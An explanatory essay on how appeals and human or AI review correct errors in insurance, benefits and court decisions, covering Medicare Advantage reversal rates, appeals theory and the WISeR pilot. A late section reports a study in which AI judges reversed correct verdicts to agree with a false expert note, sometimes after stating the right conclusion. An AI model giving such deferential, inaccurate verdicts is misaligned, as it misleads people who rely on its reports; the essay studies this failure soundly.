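A different reviewer may see a file differently, but the handover from contractor to plan explains little of the 95% reversal rate on appeal. Plans reversed 97% of the appealed refusals issued by the contractor naviHealth, and the inspector general asked whether plans were training and supervising their contractors properly. But naviHealth issued only about 58% of the nursing facility refusals, judging by its share of requests and its refusal rate. If patients appealed its refusals about as often as the others, plans must have reversed roughly 92% of the rest too, including refusals they had issued themselves.

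Medicare Advantage plans also have a reason to reverse refusals before the automatic outside review, because losing there hurts their star ratings, a public measure of quality. Medicaid and HealthCare.gov plans face no automatic outside medical review. According to KFF, the inspector general suggested that this difference may help explain why Medicare Advantage plans reverse more refusals.

That can't be the whole explanation, because refusals of stays in rehabilitation and long-term care hospitals go to the same outside reviewer, and plans upheld most of those. One possibility is that plans have more to gain by defending hospital refusals, because a long-term hospital stay costs much more than a nursing facility stay. Another is that a plan refusing a hospital stay can argue that a nursing facility would meet the patient's needs, but it may have no equally convincing alternative for someone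 refused a nursing facility.

The explanation least favorable to insurers, raised by Horný and Hoagland, is that automation makes it cheap to refuse claims first and reverse the refusals later. According to Potter, the complaint in a separate lawsuit against the insurer Cigna alleges that a system called PxDx let doctors refuse claims in batches, at about one per second. KFF raises a milder version, that insurers may prefer to reverse the few refusals people appeal rather than let the cases continue.

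UnitedHealth reverses 99.7% of appealed nursing facility refusals, so whether a refused patient gets the stay depends mostly on whether the patient, or someone at the hospital, files an appeal.

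## What does a reversal rate reveal about the errors that remain?

A reversal rate covers only the refusals that people appeal. The number of errors left among the refusals that nobody appeals depends on whether people who were wrongly refused are more likely to appeal than people who were correctly refused.

### Two insurers with the same reversal rate

Five numbers determine what appeals do to a set of denials:

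- e, the share of denials that are wrong;
- a₁ and a₀, the shares of wrong and right denials that people appeal;
- r₁ and r₀, the shares of appealed wrong and right denials that the reviewer reverses.

The reversal rate is the number of reversals divided by the number of appeals:

Reversal rate = [e × a₁ × r₁ + (1 − e) × a₀ × r₀] / [e × a₁ + (1 − e) × a₀]

Appeals correct an error only if the person appeals and the reviewer agrees, so

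Share of errors corrected = a₁ × r₁

Outsiders cannot work out how many errors remain from an institution's appeal rate and reversal rate alone, because those two rates depend on five unknowns: the share of decisions that are wrong, the rates at which people appeal wrong and right decisions, and the rates at which reviewers reverse each kind. Suppose two insurers each deny 1,000 requests. At insurer A, 300 of the denials are wrong, and people appeal 20% of the wrong denials and 5% of the right ones. At insurer B, 100 are wrong, and people appeal 60% of the wrong denials and 3.9% of the right ones. Both insurers' reviewers reverse 90% of the wrong denials they see and 10% of the right ones. Both insurers would then report an appeal rate of about 9.5% and a reversal rate of about 60%, but 246 wrong denials would remain at insurer A and 46 at insurer B.

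| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials | 300 | 100 |
| Appeals of wrong denials | 60 | 60 |
| Appeals of right denials | 35 | 35 |
| Total reversals | about 57 | about 57 |
| Reversal rate | about 60% | about 60% |
| Share of errors corrected | 18% | 54% |
| Wrong denials left standing | 246 | 46 |

A regulator who saw only the appeals would think the two insurers were equally good, although A leaves more than five times as many people wrongly denied.

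Changes in the reversal rate over time can also mislead. Suppose insurer A simplifies its appeal form, and people now appeal 40% of the wrong denials and 20% of the right ones. Appeals then correct 36% of its errors, twice as many as before, but the reversal rate falls to 47% because more correctly denied people appeal too. The rate can also fall for a worse reason. If insurer A instead used software to predict who would appeal, and approved the 60 wrongly denied people who would have appealed, its reversal rate would drop to 10% and 240 wrong denials would remain.

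### How many nursing facility refusals were wrong?

Of every 100 nursing facility refusals in the June 2024 data from HHS OIG, plans reversed about 17 on appeal and upheld about one, and nobody appealed the other 82.

If every reversal was right and every upheld refusal was correct, between 17% and 99% of all refusals were wrong. The figure is 17% if none of the 82 refusals that were not appealed was wrong, and 99% if all of them were. Appeals corrected all of the errors in the first case and 17% of them in the second. The error rate could also be below 17%, because plans may have reversed some correct refusals, for example to protect their star ratings or because a hospital sent new records.

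The width of this range equals the share of refusals that nobody appealed, so when few people appeal, the reversal rate is almost useless as a measure of error. The *Class Action Complaint* (2023) against UnitedHealth alleges an appeal rate of 0.2%. With so few appeals, a 90% reversal rate would be consistent with anything from 0.18% to 99.98% of denials being wrong.

The range can narrow if we also assume that people are at least as likely to appeal a wrong refusal as a right one. The share of wrong refusals overall then cannot be higher than the share among those appealed. For nursing facilities, the maximum falls only from 99% to 95%, the reversal rate on appeal. But for long-term care hospitals, where patients appealed 36% of refusals and won 36% of those appeals, the range shrinks from 13–77% to 13–36%.

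### Shavell's case for letting losers start appeals

In *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (1995), Steven Shavell, a Harvard professor of law and economics, based a justification for appeals on a stronger version of that assumption. He asked why a legal system should pay for appeals instead of spending more on getting the first decision right. He answered that losing parties often have information about whether the first court made a mistake. If they decide whether to appeal, the higher court hears mainly the cases the first court got wrong.

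Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions and gets 300 wrong. Spending $50 more on every decision would cost $500,000. If only the 300 people with wrong decisions appeal, and each appeal costs the agency $1,000, it would spend $300,000 on appeals.

Shavell (1996), in *Reply to a Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"*, states the condition for this sorting to work. Let Rc be the return a loser expects from an appeal if the decision was wrong, Rn the return if it was right, and c the cost of appealing. If

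Rc > c > Rn

then people appeal if and only if there was an error. With a benefit worth $5,000 and the reviewer from the insurer example, Rc is $4,500 and Rn is $500. An appeal that costs $1,000 would attract only people with wrong decisions. If it cost $100, everyone would appeal, and the state could restore the sorting with a fee. If it cost $6,000, nobody would, and the state could offer a subsidy.

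With perfect sorting, everyone with a wrong denial would appeal and no one else would. The reversal rate would then be even less informative, because this reviewer would reverse 90% of appeals whether 1% or 50% of the denials were wrong. The appeal rate would equal the share of denials that were wrong, so a regulator should watch that instead.

In practice, sorting is far from perfect. *On the Design of the Appeals Process* (Shavell, 2010) notes that about three-quarters of appeals in American courts fail, and that people who appeal don't pay the court's costs or the other side's, which encourages too many appeals.

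People also differ in how much they lose from an error. In Cook County, Liu found that property tax appeals and their rewards rise steeply with a home's value. If an appeal takes $400 worth of effort, a 10% overvaluation is worth appealing on a $543,000 home but not on a $200,000 one. A fee meant to discourage weak appeals would also discourage strong ones, especially from people with little at stake.

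### Would a sensible judge simply trust the appeal?

Schwartz (1995), in *A Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"*, raised two objections. One is that Shavell lets losers choose whether to appeal but treats the cases that reach the first court as fixed. Schwartz thought this assumption understated how much a better first court could achieve and so overstated the value of appeals.

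His more serious objection is that Shavell's judges behave like "automatons". If only people whose cases were decided wrongly appeal, a judge who understands this can reverse every decision without reading the file. Once losing parties realize that every appeal succeeds, those whose cases were decided correctly will appeal too, and an appeal will no longer indicate an error.

Shavell answered that appeals judges should consider only what happened at trial and draw no conclusion from the fact that someone appealed. The teachers of civil procedure he asked agreed that it would be unseemly, and perhaps a reversible error, for a judge to cite the appeal as a reason. Schwartz had already objected that a rational judge would have no incentive to follow such a rule.

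Shavell's answer is fairly convincing for courts, where judges usually give reasons that lawyers can criticize, but less so for an insurer that reviews its own refusals. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of appealed nursing facility refusals, which could mean that nearly all of those refusals were wrong, or that the company gives way to almost anyone who appeals. In the second case, a patient with a weak claim has as much reason to appeal as one with a strong claim.

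Appeals may also prevent errors that never appear in the figures. Shavell (2006) argues in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* that the threat of an appeal improves first decisions, even if few people appeal. But in a later model by Hubert, the threat can make decisions worse, because a judge who strongly dislikes being reversed may favor the side with more resources, and judges may put less effort into getting cases right when losers can appeal. Both arguments concern human decision-makers. An AI model doesn't worry about its reputation, so the threat of appeal can improve its decisions only through the people who build it, buy it or act on its output.

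### What can people know about a model's decision?

Shavell's litigants could hear the evidence and arguments at trial. Someone whose application a model rejects has seen nothing comparable, but may still have useful private knowledge. The rental applicant knows that she has never been evicted, so if the landlord tells her that an eviction was the reason, she can recognize the error without knowing anything about the model.

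The warehouse worker is in a weaker position, because she knows her own condition but not what the AI summary left out. If a model marks someone as a fraud risk because of a statistical pattern, that person may have no particular fact to dispute. Shavell's premise therefore holds best where the rules are clear and the person knows the relevant facts, and worst where the decision depends on a prediction.

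According to *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026), people who learn how an algorithm decides might correct an error, turning a false denial into a correct approval. They might also improve their qualifications, or game the system and turn a correct denial into a false approval. An institution that keeps its model secret to prevent gaming therefore also makes it harder for people to correct errors.

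Secrecy can also make the appeal figures look better. Suppose insurer B's customers can no longer tell wrong denials from right ones and appeal 9.5% of each. The insurer still receives 95 appeals, but its reviewer reverses only about 17. The reversal rate falls from about 60% to 18%, and the share of errors corrected falls from 54% to 9%. A regulator might conclude that the insurer's decisions had become more accurate, even though the insurer still wrongly denies the same 100 people.

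There is some experimental evidence that people are poor at choosing which algorithmic decisions to appeal. *School Choice with Appeals* (2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which algorithms assigned school places and participants could appeal. One algorithm never violated anyone's priority for a place, so under the experiment's strict rules no appeal against it could succeed. Participants still appealed in 67% of the rounds in which they were eligible. Under another algorithm, which often gave them valid claims, they appealed in 82%. That difference is much smaller than at insurer A, where people were four times as likely to appeal a wrong denial as a right one. However, the experiment's algorithms followed fixed rules rather than using AI models, and parents with a real school place at stake might choose more carefully.

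### Rereading the files

Reviewing a random sample of refusals requires no assumptions about who appeals. The 13% figure for wrong Medicare Advantage refusals comes from such a review, HHS Office of Inspector General's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022). The inspector general randomly selected 250 prior authorization refusals from those issued by 15 of the largest insurers in the first week of June 2019, and 247 were eligible.

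Coding experts checked the refusals against Medicare's coverage rules, and physicians judged medical need where it mattered. One physician could find that a patient did not need the service, but a panel of three had to agree that the patient did need it, so the procedure probably missed some wrong refusals.

The reviewers estimated that 13.3% of the refusals were wrong (95% confidence interval 8.9% to 19.3%), or 1,631 wrong refusals in one week. Insurers had reversed only about 343 of them, or 21%, within three months. Most of these reversals followed appeals. Insurers reversed every wrong refusal in the sample that someone appealed (r₁ was 100%), so most errors remained because few were appealed (a₁ was low).

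The same office had earlier found that insurers reversed about 75% of appealed refusals in 2014–2016. If the share of wrong refusals was similar in those years, treating that reversal rate as an error rate would have overstated the share by a factor of more than five.

Some reversals may not have corrected errors. In 2018, Medicare Advantage insurers refused 1.5 million prior authorization requests and reversed 86,193 of these refusals on appeal, or about 5.7%. In the 2019 sample, only 2.8% of refusals were both wrong and later reversed. If the two years are comparable, the inspector general's reviewers would have considered about half of the reversed refusals correct. Insurers may have reversed these because doctors sent missing records with the appeals. But the confidence interval for the 2.8% runs from 1.4% to 5.7%, so nearly all the reversals may have corrected errors.

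The 13% also depends on whose rules are used to define an error. One insurer refused a $112 walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because the patient had received a cane within the past five years. The reviewers counted this refusal as wrong because Medicare's rule on walkers has no such limit. But federal officials told the inspector general that insurers could add their own criteria as long as they didn't contradict Medicare's. The guidance was too vague for the inspector general to determine which of these refusals the officials would consider improper.

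Care after a hospital stay was prominent among the wrong refusals, but the sample was too small to estimate a separate rate for it. So we cannot tell from the review where nursing facility refusals fall in the 17–99% range. The review found software faults but did not measure the effect of AI.

One of these faults appeared in a separate sample of refused payments for care that patients had already received. An insurer's system had picked the wrong tax number for a physical therapy provider, so the provider looked out-of-network and the insurer refused to pay $108. The insurer noticed the error only when the inspector general asked for the file, and then reported that the same fault might have affected 163 other payment requests.

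### Comparing judges who get similar cases

Rereading files requires someone who can recognize the right answer. Researchers don't need such a person if an institution assigns cases to its decision-makers at random. TRAC's *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned* compares random assignment to a drug trial. With enough cases, each judge in a US immigration court receives an equivalent mix of asylum seekers, so the merits of the cases cannot explain why one judge grants asylum far more often than another.

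*Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication* (Fischman, 2014) shows how to calculate a minimum error rate from the gaps between judges' grant rates. Suppose three judges each decide 100 similar cases and grant 20, 30 and 60 of them. If 30 people in each set of 100 deserve to win, the strictest judge must have wrongly refused at least 10, and the most generous must have wrongly approved at least 30. That makes at least 40 errors in 300 decisions, or about 13%. Assuming any other number of deserving people gives a higher minimum.

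Fischman applied the method to 2,593 claims by Chinese asylum seekers in New York in 2003, all decided by human judges. Among judges who decided at least 50 of these claims, one granted 2% and another granted 89%. If every claim had one right answer, at least 20% of the decisions were wrong. If the law allowed either result in a fifth of the claims, at least 10% were wrong. For the judges to have made no errors, at least 84% of the claims must have had no single right answer.

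These minimums can be far too low, because two judges can grant asylum equally often but to different people. *Judicial Errors*, a study of Canadian refugee appeals, measured such disagreement using cases that passed through several stages of decision. It found that judges would disagree on at least 17% of appeals, two and a half times the estimate from existing methods. The average approval rate was 14%, so even two judges who never approved the same person would disagree on only 28%.

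The method also misses errors that all the judges share. This seriously limits its use for AI, because an agency that uses one model for every case has no differences between decision-makers to measure. The model could repeat a mistake in thousands of cases and still appear consistent.

Comparing insurers is harder than comparing judges because patients choose their plans. Medicare Advantage companies refused between 0.4% and 23% of nursing facility requests in June 2024, but part of that gap could reflect differences in their patients.

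In *The Failure of Immigration Appeals*, Hausman found that the appeals board was no more likely to reverse the deportation orders of harsher immigration judges, even though the choice of judge in some courts changed a person's chance of deportation by up to 40 percentage points. If appeals exposed errors reliably, we would expect the board to reverse harsher judges more often. But those judges tended to order people deported early, before they had found a lawyer, and people without lawyers rarely appealed. More generous judges allowed more time, so more people before them had lawyers who could appeal and win.

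The harsh judges resemble insurer A, whose reversal rate looks normal because few of the people it wrongly denies ever appeal. In these courts, the judges influenced who appealed by giving people more or less time to find a lawyer.

### Errors in the applicant's favor

All the calculations for insurers A and B start with denials, so they leave out false grants, which rarely lead to appeals. Immigration courts are a partial exception, because the government can appeal when an immigrant wins. Hausman found that the government appealed less than a tenth as often as immigrants did. When it did appeal, the board reversed generous judges more often than harsh ones, a difference between judges that did not show up in immigrants' appeals.

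Medicare Advantage plans approved about 48.7 million prior authorization requests in full in 2024. If 1% of those approvals were wrong, that would be 487,000 false grants, nearly as many as the 533,000 false denials that the 13% figure would imply for the same year. The true share could be much higher or lower than 1%, and there is no way to estimate it from the appeal figures. An insurer that adjusted its software only in response to successful appeals would learn about its false denials but not its false grants.

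## Does a second look by a human correct the machine?

Many laws on AI decisions rely on a person to catch the software's mistakes, either before the decision goes out or after someone appeals. That person has to notice that an output is wrong and then be willing and able to overrule it. The employee who spent twenty minutes on the rental application had the time and the authority, but he still believed the false eviction record.

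Researchers have mostly studied people who see a machine's advice before making a first decision, so there is little direct evidence about appeals. A reviewer on appeal has some advantages over the people in these studies, because the person appealing can point to the mistake and send new evidence.

### Why people let a wrong answer through

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when your own evidence should lead you to reject it, or to miss a problem because the software didn't flag it. Anchoring is a subtler effect, in which the first answer a person sees pulls their own estimate toward it, even if they never adopt that answer. A reviewer who would have approved fourteen therapy sessions unprompted might settle on twelve after seeing that the software recommended ten.

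Reviewers who are short of time have less chance to look for contrary evidence, and even with enough time, a reviewer with little authority may spot an error and still let it stand. If an employer threatened to fire staff who departed from the software's estimates, as the nH Predict plaintiffs allege and UnitedHealth denies, training those staff to recognize automation bias would not help much.

In 2022 Ben Green of the University of Michigan published *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, an influential critique of 41 such policies. He concluded that people were mostly unable to do what the policies asked of them. He argued that the policies therefore gave false reassurance and helped agencies justify faulty tools. Green wanted agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight worked before they adopted an algorithm. Later studies have tested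 more experts, some of them making real decisions.

### Pathologists who gave up a right answer

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in tissue images. Each judged 20 images without AI and, two weeks later, judged the same images with an AI estimate on the screen. In each round, they had ten seconds per image for half of the images.

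The researchers counted an answer as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true value, a level that matters for DNA testing. In 38 of the 560 AI-assisted assessments, or about 7%, someone who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer after wrong advice. In another 29, good advice led someone from a wrong answer to a right one. Yet the estimates were more accurate on average with AI. Without a time limit, they were off by 11.7 percentage points instead of 13.6. So a tool can improve people's estimates on average and still move more of them to the wrong side of a threshold than to the right side. This matters in benefits and insurance, where many decisions depend on a threshold.

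The 7% is a share of all 560 assessments, including those in which the AI was right. If, for example, the experts had started out right and the AI had been wrong in 140 of them, the experts would have switched to a wrong answer in 27% of those cases. But nobody judged the images twice without AI, so some of the 38 changes from right to wrong may have happened by chance.

Anchoring was easier to detect. In the researchers' statistical model, an expert's own earlier answer had a weight of 0.55 in the final estimate, and the AI's answer had 0.44. With those weights, an expert who first estimated 20% and then saw an AI estimate of 40% would end up at about 29%, on the other side of the line.

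When experts changed a right estimate to a wrong one, their estimates were off by 27.8 points with the ten-second limit and 19.4 without it. The limit did not make these changes more common. More experienced experts relied less on the AI. Those who felt more confident while using it relied on it more, so a reviewer's confidence is poor evidence that they checked the AI's output.

### Admissions officers and judges

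At a selective American university, the machine's output made much less difference. For *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) built two models that predicted an applicant's chance of admission. The models were about equally accurate, but they gave 73% of the 19,545 applicants different scores on a scale of 1 to 10. The researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw for each applicant. If officers relied on the score, applicants should have done better when the officers saw the higher of the two.

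Showing the higher score raised the admission rate by 0.42 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). But only about 4% of these applicants were admitted when officers saw the lower score, so the data are compatible with anything from a slight fall in admissions to a meaningful rise of about a quarter. The two scores differed by a single point in 45% of the disagreements, and larger gaps did not consistently raise or lower admissions.

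The officers also had good reasons not to defer to the score. The university offered it as a rough guide to which files deserved attention, and nobody was rejected because of it. The officers read recommendation letters that the models did not have. An examiner who gets a recommended refusal and a summary of the file is in a much weaker position to disagree. The experiment also could not show whether officers catch mistakes that both models make, because it compared the models only where they disagreed.

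Judges seem to resist software too. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on tools that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date. Most of these tools use older statistical methods, not machine learning. It found that they had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions, and found no evidence that judges relied on them too much. In the first randomized field trial, which covered 1,891 cases, judges who saw a tool's recommendation followed it 70% of the time. That figure probably overstates the tool's influence, since the judges would have made many of the same decisions anyway. Their error rates did not differ significantly from those in cases without a recommendation. In Virginia, a sentencing tool's influence declined over time.

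Whether overrides improve decisions is a separate question, and the answers vary:

- Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, narrowed the gap between the shares of Black and white children referred for investigation from 20% under the algorithm alone to 9%, according to research that Lee and colleagues cite.
- In another child welfare study they cite, staff were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval.
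- In Kentucky, judges departed from a recommended bail default more harshly for Black defendants than for comparable white ones.
- Some judges in a study of 62 made better bail decisions than the algorithm. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that these judges paid attention to aggravating circumstances, while the worse ones tended to jail people with out-of-state addresses, which is a poor predictor of misconduct.

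This later work weakens Green's claim that people can't review software's decisions effectively, since many people do overrule software and some do it well. But it supports his demand for evidence, because a high override rate can accompany better decisions, worse ones or, as in the randomized trial, no measurable change. Human review seems most useful when the reviewer has relevant information that the software lacked.

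### WISeR: clinicians check Medicare's AI

Since January 2026, Medicare has been testing this safeguard in its Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model, which applies prior authorization to 13 services in traditional Medicare, including steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. The pilot covers Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington and is due to run until the end of 2031, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*. In each state, one technology company reviews requests with the help of AI or similar tools. Doctors who don't request authorization in advance face a review before Medicare pays. In 2024, 207,500 people in the six states received one of the services, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026).

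CMS requires a licensed clinician to make any decision against payment. The rule does not cover approvals. Texas Medicine Today's *WISeR Online Prior Auth Process for Original Medicare Shows Promise* reports that Cohere Health, the company in Texas, says it approves most online requests in real time.

Texas also provides the only published sign of what the clinicians do. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* cites Washington Post reporting that about 62% of requests there were approved at first, and 84% after physicians at Cohere reviewed the rest. The physicians therefore approved about 58% of the requests that had not been approved at first (22 of every 38).

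These figures don't show that the software was wrong 58% of the time, because the first stage may pass along anything it can't approve automatically, and the physicians may have seen more records. They also don't show whether the remaining 16% deserved refusal. Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026) notes that private Medicare plans often approve more than 90% of requests, but also that the Texas figures cover a short period in one state. CMS chose these services because it suspected overuse, so a lower approval rate is not surprising.

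The companies earn a share of what Medicare saves when a request does not lead to a paid claim. The share can be up to 20%, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group cited in Fierce Healthcare's *Nonprofit Electronic Frontier Foundation sues CMS over AI prior authorization demonstration*. A company gets nothing for a refusal that the patient overturns on appeal, and CMS reduces its pay for late or inaccurate decisions. But government records that EFF (2026) obtained show that low quality scores cut payments by only 5% to 10%.

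If a company's share of the savings is 20%, refusing a $1,000 treatment earns it $200, or $180 after the largest quality cut. In traditional Medicare's older prior authorization programs, appeals reversed about 2% of all refusals. At that rate, the average refusal would still earn the company about $176, so appeals hardly change its incentive to refuse. CMS can also audit companies and remove them from the pilot, which may deter them more. Still, the clinician who is supposed to catch a wrong refusal reviews it for a company that earns more if the refusal stands.

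EFF sued for the records in March and published about 1,000 pages in September. They show that two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that Virtix Health, the company in Washington, refused more than it approved. One request went unanswered for 83 days. Innovaccer, in Ohio, told CMS before the launch that its software wasn't ready and that it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready.

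*New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) announced a second release of more than 800 pages in October. The release included warnings that CMS had sent to four of the six companies, and *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* (Hanson, 2026) describes these warnings. Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter. Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters. CMS told Virtix that it had received complaints about blank or incomplete letters and about "denial patterns that raise questions". Genzeon took responsibility for its backlog, and Zyter replied that its problems were technical and had not affected clinical review.

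Hanson points out that the letters don't establish that anyone lost necessary care. Some accounts do describe harmful delays. A report from Senator Cantwell's office describes a Washington man whose back pain kept him from leaving the house. WISeR refused his injection on March 4 and approved it on March 30, after his provider appealed. Virtix told a local radio station that any pilot brings challenges, according to OPB's *Washington seniors face denied, delayed care under AI Medicare review program* (2026).

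The government argues that WISeR changes neither what Medicare covers nor the right to appeal. CMS says its clinicians follow "standardized, transparent and evidence-based procedures" (quoted in The Dispute Index, *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review*, 2026). *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that officials also argue that prior authorization reduces fraud and contains costs. They have a reasonable case that some of this spending needed attention, since Medicare's spending on skin substitutes rose from about $510 million in 2019 to $10.3 billion in 2024. However, KFF attributes most of that increase to higher prices, which prior authorization doesn't affect.

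The published records don't show whether the clinicians correct the AI. EFF doubts that they have enough time and authority to overrule it, but the records leave out what the software recommended in each case, what the clinician decided and how long the clinician took. CMS could require the companies to report all three. When Think Global Health asked about refusals, two of the companies referred it to CMS for the data.

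WISeR has so far survived attempts to end it. In May, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that CMS should have submitted the pilot to Congress before starting it. A House committee approved a ban on funding the pilot in June, but that bill stalled. In July, the Senate defeated a repeal in a party-line vote of 46 to 50 (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). As of November, the pilot was still running under a temporary spending law that expires on December 11, so Congress will soon have another chance to stop it.

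### Fresh or deferential review

A reviewer's power to correct errors also depends on the question they must decide. In a fresh review, which lawyers call *de novo*, the reviewer decides the case as if nobody had decided it before. In a deferential review, the reviewer decides only whether the first decision was reasonable. American disability claimants can get both, first from an administrative law judge who decides the case afresh, and then from a federal court that mainly checks whether the agency applied the law correctly and had enough evidence for a reasonable person to accept its conclusion.

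Suppose a reviewer thinks the warehouse worker with the back injury probably can't do a desk job but accepts that a reasonable examiner could disagree. The worker wins under fresh review but loses under deferential review.

When courts defer to the first decision-maker, it is usually because that person had expertise or heard the witnesses. Those reasons are weak if an examiner adopted an AI recommendation without opening the records, because the court would in effect be deferring to the software. The software's recommendation is not based on meeting the claimant, and a score without reasons gives the reviewer little to assess.

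Fresh review can also add errors. Suppose an AI-assisted process issues 1,000 refusals and gets 90% of them right, while a reviewer working alone would get 80% right. If the reviewer decided all of them afresh, the number of errors would double from 100 to 200. But suppose people with wrong refusals appeal more often, as Shavell expected, and half of 100 appealed refusals are wrong. The same reviewer would reduce the errors among those 100 from 50 to 20. In that case, fresh review would make more sense for appeals than for every decision.

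### Should the reviewer see the AI's answer?

A reviewer with full power to make a new decision may still be anchored to the AI's answer. Hiding that answer prevents this, and Britain's Department for Work and Pensions does something similar by withholding its model's risk score from the employees who check benefit advances.

Blind review also shows where the person and the machine disagree. Suppose 100 of 1,000 AI refusals are wrong, and a blind reviewer judges 85% of cases correctly, whether or not the AI was right. The reviewer will disagree with 85 of the wrong refusals and 135 of the right ones. A third person who examines those 220 cases could correct up to 85 of the 100 errors. If seeing the AI's answer makes the reviewer drop half of the disagreements in each group, the third person has only 110 cases to examine but could correct only about 43 errors, leaving the other 57 in place.

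Blind review deprives the reviewer of the machine's good advice, which helped the pathologists on average. One compromise is for reviewers to record their own answer before seeing the AI's, then explain any change in writing. The pathology experiment suggests that recording the answer matters, because its participants had already judged every image alone and still gave the AI's estimate almost as much weight as their own.

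A reviewer who handles only appeals knows that the first answer was a refusal, even if the agency hides the score and the reasons. The agency could prevent this by mixing in some approved files, but that would add work.

### Can a second AI review the first?

A second AI system could reread every refusal at low cost and without time pressure. How much it helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose again that 100 of 1,000 refusals are wrong. A second model that is right 90% of the time and makes mistakes independently of the first would miss 10 of them. If it repeated 60% of the first model's mistakes, it would miss 60.

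Two models can disagree often and still have correlated errors. The two admissions models gave most applicants different scores, but the scores were strongly correlated (0.75). Neither model had the recommendation letters, so both would have undervalued an applicant whose main strength was in the letters.

A second AI may also defer to the first decision. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) reports a November test of this, in which AI models judged whether other AI systems had completed computing tasks. The judges could run code, query databases and inspect files, and the researchers knew the right answers. The researchers first had each model judge a task three times and took the majority verdict. They then repeated this with a false note claiming that an expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion.

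The note led a model to reverse up to 40% of its correct verdicts. It had some effect on all four models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba, and on all five sets of tasks. In one example, the AI judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had been moved correctly but still marked the work as failed. The two Anthropic models followed this pattern in 67% to 75% of their harmful changes, gathering the evidence, stating the correct conclusion and then reversing it to agree with the note. They changed correct verdicts more often in the runs where they investigated more.

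None of the four was the strongest model available by then, but more capable models in the study were not reliably more resistant. The note had the most effect when it was confident and came from an expert. A note attributed to an earlier AI judge had less effect, though still a substantial one. On four of the five sets of tasks, the models were also more easily persuaded to fail good work than to pass bad work. If the same held for benefit claims, an AI review would be more likely to uphold a wrong refusal than a wrong approval.

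The researchers tried four fixes on one of the Anthropic models. The table shows how often the note still changed a right verdict to a wrong one, and how often it changed a wrong verdict to a right one.

| Fix | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| One-line warning not to defer to earlier verdicts | 5% | 12% |
| Checking advice drawn from the model's past runs | 8% | 13% |
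| Requirement to cite evidence for each criterion | 16% | 19% |
| Second pass to audit any failing verdict | 16% | 29% |

The warning worked best, but it also removed more than half of the helpful changes. Brown and colleagues found that about a third of the helpful changes came from better investigation, so an earlier opinion can prompt a useful check.

These were computing tasks, and nobody has shown that AI would handle a disability file the same way. But an appeal file normally includes an earlier decision from someone with authority, which is what misled the models. An agency could remove that decision before giving the file to the second AI, which is easier than keeping it from a human colleague. It could also run the review twice, with and without the decision, and send the case to a person if the answers differ. Both runs would need the original records, not the first tool's summary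 of them.

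## What must people be told before they can contest a decision?

A reviewer is more likely to find a mistake if the person appealing can point to it. To do that, the person needs to know:

- that an institution has made a decision about them, and what part AI played in it;
- the reasons for the decision;
- the facts about them that the institution relied on;
- the rule or standard it applied;
- the grounds on which a reviewer would change the result.

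Australian officials already have to provide much of the information people need to contest a decision. Lyons, Velloso and Miller explain in *Designing for Contestation* (2019) that someone who can appeal a government decision can ask for a statement of reasons. The statement should contain the findings of fact, the evidence for them and the reasons for the decision.

The information people need depends on the kind of mistake. The rental applicant could spot the false eviction record by reading her file, but the file would not show her that the landlord had applied an unlawful rule. Being told that AI was involved matters most when the software caused the error. The warehouse worker, for example, has little reason to ask what a summary left out if she thinks the examiner read her records. Knowing the grounds for reversal helps people choose what to argue, since arguing that a rule is too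 strict is pointless if the reviewer can only correct data.

Houston's school district rated teachers with a statistical method called EVAAS and ended some of their contracts based on the ratings. The company that designed EVAAS kept the source code and method secret. According to Lyons and colleagues, twelve teachers and their union successfully argued in court that this violated due process, because they could not meaningfully challenge the terminations.

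### A true explanation can hide the mistake

A counterfactual explanation describes how the facts would have had to differ to change the decision, for example "had your income been higher, you would have been approved". These explanations are easy for software to produce and for people to understand.

Take the earlier loan applicant, who earns $4,000 a month. A car loan she has already repaid raises the debt payments in her file to $1,800, or 45% of her income, and the lender's limit is 40%. Suppose the lender also breaks the law by allowing men payments of up to 45%. Three counterfactual explanations would then be true:

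| Explanation | What she can do with it |
|---|---|
| Had your income been $4,500, you would have been approved | Earn more and apply again |
| Had your payments been $1,600, you would have been approved | Contest the data, because she really pays $1,500 |
| Had you been a man, you would have been approved | Contest the rule |

If the lender sends her only the explanation about income, she gets sound advice for recourse but doesn't learn about either mistake. She might spend a year trying to earn another $500 a month to qualify for a loan she should already have.

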